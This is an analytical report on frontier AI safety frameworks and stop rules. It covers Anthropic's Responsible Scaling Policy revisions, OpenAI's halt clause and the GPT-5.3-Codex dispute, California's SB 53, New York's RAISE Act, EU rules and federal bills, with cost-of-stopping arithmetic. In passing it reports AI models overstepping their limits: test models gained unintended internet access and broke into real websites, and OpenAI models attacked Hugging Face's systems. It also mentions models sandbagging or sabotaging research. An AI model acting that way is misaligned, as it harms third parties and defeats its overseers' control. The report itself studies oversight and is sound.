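Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. It dropped its promise to pause around February 2026. OpenAI's halt clause was still in force that August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. Nearly three weeks later it delayed its next large training run, although the policy did not require a delay.

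### Three versions of the promise

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and level 3 was for models that could substantially help someone to cause a catastrophe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, in effect promising to keep S, the cost of stopping, low.

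The Long-Term Benefit Trust in the table is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Help with catastrophic misuse; early signs of autonomy | Help with weapons of mass destruction; automating AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research |
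| Required response | The safeguards listed for the level | Safeguards that achieve a stated result | Keep level 3 safeguards; publish goals and risk reports |
| Pausing | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Exception for rivals | Extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Built into the promise to delay |
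| Who may amend it | The board, after consulting the Trust | The same, on a proposal from the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer | The same |
| Who must be told | Board, Trust and public | Also the US government, if a model needs more than level 2 | Board, Trust, staff and public, with redactions for some |

The board could always rewrite the policy, so it bound the managers below the board more than it bound the company.

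Some early changes to the policy followed lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests in one field that were not designed to give the required safety margin, a factor of six in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). Version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence. It also said it would track compliance better. The three-day delay was trivial, but both new rules were looser than the ones Anthropic had missed.

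### What the February 2026 rewrite took out

Version 3.0 kept the level 3 safeguards that Anthropic already had in place. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new text no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. They also note that security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model is now on a list of recommendations for the whole industry instead of being a company commitment.

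Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains two promises to delay, both limited to models past the automated research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

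Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. The second is also hard to trigger. Suppose four competitors are near the threshold, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 70% chance of getting strong evidence that each one is careful. The chance that it gets this evidence about all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. In other circumstances, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing", which leaves the decision to Anthropic, as it would be without a policy.

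Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it released version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had arrived. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also find the highest safeguards impossible to build alone. A study by the research institute RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

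Williams and Freund report a further reason, which applies to stop rules generally. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could force a pause. When the party that would have to halt also makes the assessment that triggers the halt, the rule penalizes it for reporting honestly, much as firms get worse information when they punish managers for bad results. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the halt, but it could instead have kept the halt and had somebody else make the assessment.

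Some readers felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic would be unable to back out of its commitments, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him the same thing more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly was more honest than silently breaking them just before a release.

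Williams and Freund came to a similar view. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred that it admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. But they still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and explains why the company is going ahead will draw much less. In the opening inequality, this lowers F, the penalty for continuing.

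The new version is stricter in one respect, because the board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway. But since July, Anthropic has had to give the complete risk reports to at least 200 staff, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance, as version 3.0 had promised. Fewer people can now check the company's published case against the full evidence.

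### How close the changes came to the thresholds

| Change to the policy | Nearby event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025: drops a promise to define tests for the next level by the time it builds models at the current one | Level 3 safeguards switched on 52 days later |
| 14 May 2025: level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Claude Opus 4 released under level 3 eight days later |
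| 24 February 2026: removes the lower of two thresholds for automated research | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that this threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026: redefines the remaining research threshold | A risk report covering models as of 15 July finds the threshold not met |

The release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft and filters that block help with weapons. Under a rule that required proof, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with weaker safeguards.

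The security change eight days earlier is harder to judge. Under the old text, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text exempted it from stopping any sophisticated insider, such as an employee who knows the systems well. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This explanation concerns how much harm a theft could do, which is the right kind of reason under the Nicoll Highway test for an honest revision. But the changelog cites no new evidence, and the same reasoning was available in March, when Anthropic last revised the policy. If Anthropic could not meet the old requirement by 22 May, the unrevised policy would have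 required it to hold back Opus 4.

In February 2026, the lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy then removed both the threshold and the requirement to make that case.

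Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so it was not a quick response to Opus 4.6. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground as the case the threshold would have required. Even so, Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was about to matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

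In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. He would like developers to honour thresholds even when they seem wrong at the time, because people rushing towards a release will always find reasons why a crossing should not count.

### Twice the speed, or 1.97 times

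Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the research threshold. Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could become twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. "Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the threshold is an 81-fold increase in effective compute in one year.

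Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would not be enough. The year would then bring 3 × 9 = 27, and because

log 27 / log 9 = 1.5

overall progress would be only one and a half times as fast. The July revision ruled out another case. Suppose discoveries have become harder, so that a year without AI help would bring a factor of 3, and AI help restores it to 9. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch a runaway loop in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and steady progress is not one. That is a sensible distinction, though it makes the threshold harder for an outsider to read.

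In August, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

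METR had spent 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's finding that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval is so wide that the odds of the true figure being above 2 are close to even. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

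When a measurement cannot settle whether a threshold has been passed, the outcome depends on the rule for handling uncertainty. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, so it acted as if the model had. In August 2026, with an estimate just below 2, it reported that the threshold had not been met.

Outsiders can't easily check the numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

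On 10 November Anthropic changed its answer in a document for investors in its coming share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had now determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected as well as observed progress, which gives an earlier warning than counting observed progress alone.

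Declaring the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy lists research into much stronger security, central records of all critical development work, tests of how models behave, and an in-house team that is better at getting past the company's filters than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic finished the last of these on 6 October, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The policy also requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report once a model crosses the threshold. It is debatable whether the November announcement triggers that requirement, because Anthropic had said the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not cross the threshold.

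The research threshold is now what this report calls an alert level, unless one of the two promises about competitors applies. Anthropic declared the threshold early, and just before selling shares, when no pause was at stake, which supports its point about incentives.

### The delays of 2026

On 14 August Anthropic published its 186-page risk report and said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards listed there, Axios reported. Mowshowitz doubted that the company's monitoring was good enough to support this claim. Anthropic's models had gained unintended internet access during tests and broken into real websites in three cases, and the company noticed only when problems at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

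A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's growing role in building its successors could outpace efforts to understand and control it. He said that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Amodei expected to discover this. The promise includes no threshold or quantity to monitor, and Anthropic would decide whether its condition had been met.

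The second essay also announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

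The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the six weeks. A delayed training run holds back only the work that needs the new model, and researchers can use the time to prepare a better run. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research proceeds, so it could be well off, but the true figure would have to be at least ten times larger to reach a month. The six weeks may still be useful for security work that has to be finished before training starts.

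Anthropic chose whether to delay, when, and for how long, and a company without any policy could have done the same, so none of this is evidence that the policy is binding. The delay does show that Anthropic's leaders would accept some loss for safety without being forced to. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic lost little of its lead, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if stopping meant falling six months behind.

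The delay also has an earliest restart date, but Anthropic has published no test that it must pass by then. The 18-hour pause at Preston New Road had a similar weakness, although the operator at least had to check the well before restarting. The 14-day wait is closer to a real stop rule because it was fixed in advance for models that do not yet exist. It will first be seriously tested when a new model looks very useful well before the 14 days are over.

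### What other developers promise to stop

By the end of 2025 twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks. That December, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored all of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any capability threshold at which the company would pause development.

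Such a score measures what a company has written down, so a developer that ignores its detailed framework could score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The total also depends on how the researchers weighted very different criteria, and it goes out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its policy less than three months later.

In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols, if models approached a threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it said only that its response might include a hold, and that whether it followed the framework could depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures.

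Meta's framework of the same month was firmer. The company would stop development if a model reached its critical level and nobody could reduce the risk. To reach that level, the model had to "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the clause might not apply if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible. xAI's framework of August 2025 set numerical limits, for example on how often a model answered dangerous questions, but its shutdown clause covered an emergency in a system already running.

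| Framework | What sets off the halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches Critical | Further development |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Available safeguards may not be enough | Possibly deployment or development |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and the risk can't be reduced | Development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Keeping a system running would make a catastrophe materially likelier | That system, temporarily |
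| Anthropic, July 2026 | A research-threshold model, plus a clear lead or careful competitors | Development and deployment, as needed |

In every row, the developer decides whether the condition is met. Meta and OpenAI make the firmest promises on paper, but the word "uniquely" gives Meta a loophole, and OpenAI has one because it decides when a model is Critical.

### Does stopping alone hand the lead to someone worse?

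Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy.

Suppose a careful and a careless developer are racing to build the first dangerous model. The chance of disaster is 2% if the careful one builds it first and 6% if the careless one does. The careful developer can cut its own risk to 1% by pausing, but it may lose its lead.

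| | Chance that the careful developer is first | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 70% | 3.2% |
| Short pause | 65% | 2.75% |
| Long pause | 40% | 4% |

With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile as long as the careful developer's chance of being first stays above 56%. Fear of rivals is therefore a strong argument against a long pause in a close race, but a weak one against a short pause. If the AI Futures Project is right that a six-week delay sets a developer back two or three days, that fear is hardly a reason to avoid such delays. OpenAI released Astra within a month of announcing its August pause.

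The table assumes that only the first dangerous model matters. That is roughly right for misuse, because a terrorist who can get help from a careless company's model doesn't need a careful company's. The assumption fits poorly when a model escapes its developer's control. A rival's uncontrollable model doesn't make one's own any safer, so each adds to the danger, and stopping removes one source of it. Theft also complicates the argument, because a developer that trains a powerful model before it can protect it may give the lead to whoever steals it.

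A developer's choice also changes what its rivals do. Amodei admits in his second essay that being ahead accelerates the field, so continuing may also speed up the careless developer. Williams and Freund thought a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act together. Nobody has tested this, and if governments and competitors had ignored the pause, the careful developer would have lost its lead for nothing.

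Every developer can also describe itself as the careful one. The negotiators who read the same court file but disagreed about a fair award give reason to doubt that judgement. Under its policy, Anthropic must submit the argument to the Trust for approval when it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The trustees own no shares in the company, but they would have to base their decision on a comparison with competitors written by Anthropic's own staff.

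## Laws that hold AI developers to their own thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, and OpenAI decided when its halt clause applied, both without needing anyone's permission. Since January 2026, however, California has been able to fine large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, and New York will be able to do the same from January 2027. In both states, companies still write their own thresholds and may change them. The European Union also lets companies set their own thresholds, but its regulator can order a model off the market.

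### How a promise becomes a duty

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law itself contains no list of forbidden abilities and no test scores, but it sets a fine for failing to comply with the framework, which makes the company's published commitments legally binding.

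A catastrophic risk here is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of this word for word. The EU's rules come from its 2024 AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

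| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sets the threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, under the code's rules |
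| May the developer amend it? | Yes, publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if it informs the Commission |
| What it must report | Risk summaries at each release and, for in-house use, every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | A safety report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Who can order a stop | Nobody | Nobody, on safety grounds | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
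| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

New York also requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the penalty for not having a statement is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the law.

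California and New York both weakened their laws before they took effect. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

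California's amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody died or was injured, so the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

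The rule on amendments leaves an even bigger gap. A developer has 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change, and the law doesn't require it to do so before the change takes effect. A company could apparently loosen a threshold, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its reasons four weeks later. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments at release, so outsiders might notice. But nobody would have to approve the change, whereas the owner of a nuclear reactor needs the regulator's consent to alter a limit in its licence.

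Legislators had a reason to let companies set their own thresholds, because tests of AI models go out of date within months and a number written into a statute in 2025 would probably be useless by now. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around laws that require developers to publish and implement their own frameworks. The drawback of this flexibility is that a strict framework creates more legal duties than a lax one.

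### The European rules on accepting risk

The EU's code comes closer to a stop rule. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

A company that signed has to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, in these steps:

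1. It defines tiers of risk in measurable terms, usually as things a model can do. At least one tier has to be above what the model has already reached.
2. It writes down how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in testing and for later gains in ability.
3. It tests the model and makes the judgement.
4. It goes on with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company must first put that right, for example by adding safeguards or holding the model back.

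The fourth step covers development as well as release, and it applies before a model becomes too dangerous, whereas OpenAI's halt clause applies only once a model has reached Critical. However, a company also writes its own definition of "acceptable", so it could test honestly and then choose a standard lax enough to pass, as with the Brumadinho dam. The Commission can see the company's reasoning and object.

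The Commission can also test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a company that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. They are most effective against a model that is already on sale. Withdrawing a product doesn't stop a company in California from training an unreleased model, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

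### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High, the lower of the two capability thresholds for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, and treated the model as if it had. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that this threshold required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

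The clause at issue in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company deploys a model rated High in hacking on a large scale internally. A misaligned model might hide its abilities or sabotage research, and one that is good at hacking could do more damage because it might get past the company's own security.

OpenAI replied that the clause was ambiguous. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had "recently realized" that readers might think the safeguards applied to every model at High. OpenAI said it had meant them to apply only when hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so it believed it had complied.

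If the clause applied to every model at High, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it had complied. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that this did not protect against harm in the way a proper safety report on internal use would require.

Even on OpenAI's reading, its case has a weak point. It treated the model as High because it could not rule out that level of hacking ability, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, so the lack of evidence is weak support for its position. The same document reports that simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of work. Neither observation proves that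 the model had the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but OpenAI had not said what that level was.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, said the clause did not look ambiguous to him. He objected that OpenAI had neither followed its framework nor updated it before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The law also exempts misleading statements about compliance if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exemption does not cover a failure to comply, but OpenAI could still argue that it had complied with the framework as it understood it.

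Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and the office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face breach, a second Fortune article returned to the February dispute and reported no action by the state (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, now argued that models which had attacked another company for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI may still have been right about GPT-5.3-Codex, since the breach involved newer models. But the breach shows that autonomy arrived within months, while OpenAI was still working on a way to measure it.

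### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates this document as its framework under California law, and it also serves as the public summary that the EU code requires. The new document's highest tier for hacking, Tier 3, repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word.

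It has no clause that halts development at that tier. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that OpenAI would not approve further development of a model with unacceptable risk, but the document does not state this. Reaching Tier 3 has no automatic consequence and is only one consideration in what the document, like the older framework, calls a holistic judgement. The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and manipulation of the public has no tiers yet.

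The promise to halt remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond the law. So when Astra reached Critical in the summer, California probably could not have enforced the halt clause, even if OpenAI had openly ignored it. A lawyer could instead invoke SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, since a published promise that the company did not intend to keep might count as one. But the lawyer would have to prove what OpenAI intended, which is much harder than showing that a training run continued.

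OpenAI made the change three and a half months after the Midas complaint, which might suggest that it moved its riskier promises out of the law's reach. But it also had an innocent reason, since it needed one document to satisfy several laws with different definitions. Separating that document from the promises may even have saved the halt clause, which a cautious lawyer might otherwise have advised deleting.

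Every enforceable framework creates this temptation. Suppose a company makes ten specific promises and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. The chance that it breaks at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A company that promises only to take "appropriate measures" has almost no risk of being fined for breaking its promise. If the state caught every breach, the ten promises would cost an average of $500,000 a year at SB 53's maximum fine, which a large company might accept in order to be trusted. At $100 million per violation, they would cost $50 million, and the company's lawyers would probably persuade it to use vaguer wording. Raising the fine can therefore produce weaker promises unless someone other than the company sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. The EU code partly does this by requiring measurable tiers. New York's law requires companies to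 describe their approach "in detail", and the state's financial regulator can write further rules.

### What a million-dollar fine can deter

Under the condition derived in the opening section, a company stops when qD + pF ≥ S, where qD is the company's own expected loss from a disaster, p is the chance of enforcement, F is the fine, and S is the cost of stopping.

The smallest company to which SB 53 applies in full would have revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day. Suppose its framework requires it to delay a new model by six weeks, the minimum delay Anthropic announced in November. Existing products would keep selling, so assume the delay costs a fifth of revenue over that time. S is then about $11.5 million. If releasing the model without the delay adds a 0.2% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $2 billion, qD is $4 million, and the fine has to make up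 the remaining $7.5 million.

| Chance of enforcement | Fine needed | Multiple of SB 53's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.5 million | 7.5 |
| 50% | $15 million | 15 |
| 10% | $75 million | 75 |

Even if enforcement were certain, a $1 million fine would fall $6.5 million short of the $7.5 million needed. The $10 million fine in the earlier version of the bill would have been enough if the chance of enforcement were at least 75%. The attorney general might argue that a company had committed several violations, and eight would be enough if each were certain to bring a $1 million fine. But the law doesn't say whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation.

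The one-fifth figure is a guess. A company in a close race might lose much more from a six-week delay, and one with plenty of other work might lose much less. But if the company ignored its own share of a disaster, a $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would outweigh only a delay of less than four days.

The $1 million fine also stays the same as companies grow. A developer with a hundred times the revenue would lose about $1.15 billion from the same delay. The EU's maximum fine grows with the company. For any firm with a turnover above €500 million, it is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. The delay in this example costs 8.4 days of revenue so, leaving qD aside, the maximum fine would outweigh the delay if the chance of enforcement were at least 77%. That would be hard for a new regulator to achieve, but it is possible.

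Laws can also raise p. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report violations to the attorney general, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This could help when only insiders can see a breach. However, the protection covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from it. New York's law has no such protection.

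### Costs other than fines

A company caught breaking its framework loses more than the fine. Call this extra loss C, so that the condition becomes

qD + p(F + C) ≥ S

With a 50% chance of being caught, F + C has to reach $15 million in the example, so C must be $14 million, or 2.8% of a year's revenue. The fine alone is too small to deter a breach, but losing about one customer in 35 would make up the difference.

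Lawsuits are one source of C. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state accuses them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and a court order to change the company's conduct. If a court counted 100,000 users as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. The suit concerns harm to users, not a breach of the Preparedness Framework, but it shows that an ordinary consumer protection law can carry much larger penalties than SB 53.

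State officials also responded to the Hugging Face breach, even though it fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), attorneys general from several states faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was isolated. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that attorneys general had earlier secured commitments from OpenAI about this kind of safety decision. States can enforce such commitments, and the company can't simply rewrite them.

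SB 53 may do more through the reactions of customers, investors and staff than through its fine. If a court ruled that a company had broken its published promise, they would have a reason to act, because they would no longer have to choose between the company's reading of a clause and a watchdog's. But somebody has to bring a case first. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI has suffered some bad publicity, but customers have had no ruling to rely on.

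### Three bills in Congress

No federal law lets anyone stop a frontier model on these grounds, but three serious proposals were pending in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

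The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with a provision letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Companies would also have to publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent verifiers, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's office said then that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but her revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and sets no binding federal safety standards.

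Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's abilities grow.

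All three would let an outside body stop a model, which neither state law does. The three differ in what happens if that body is late.

| | What the government can do | If it has not acted in time |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict development when catastrophe is imminent (July version) | The developer carries on |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval for a release | The model stays unreleased |
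| SAFE AI Act | Block a dangerous model | The developer carries on, unless passing an evaluation becomes a condition of release |

The last column follows from how each power works, and a single clause could reverse it. For example, Congress could amend the MONITOR Act so that a model is approved if the regulator doesn't respond within 60 days.

The July version of FRONTIER would require the secretary to find that a catastrophe was imminent. This standard of proof is about as high as the one at Davis-Besse, where the inspector general faulted staff for wanting near-proof of a danger. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, but one required only for release would come too late for a model that escapes during testing. Evaluators inside the company, as in SAFE AI, could see such a model earlier.

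Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking capability in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that Astra's was Critical.

### When the regulator can't keep up

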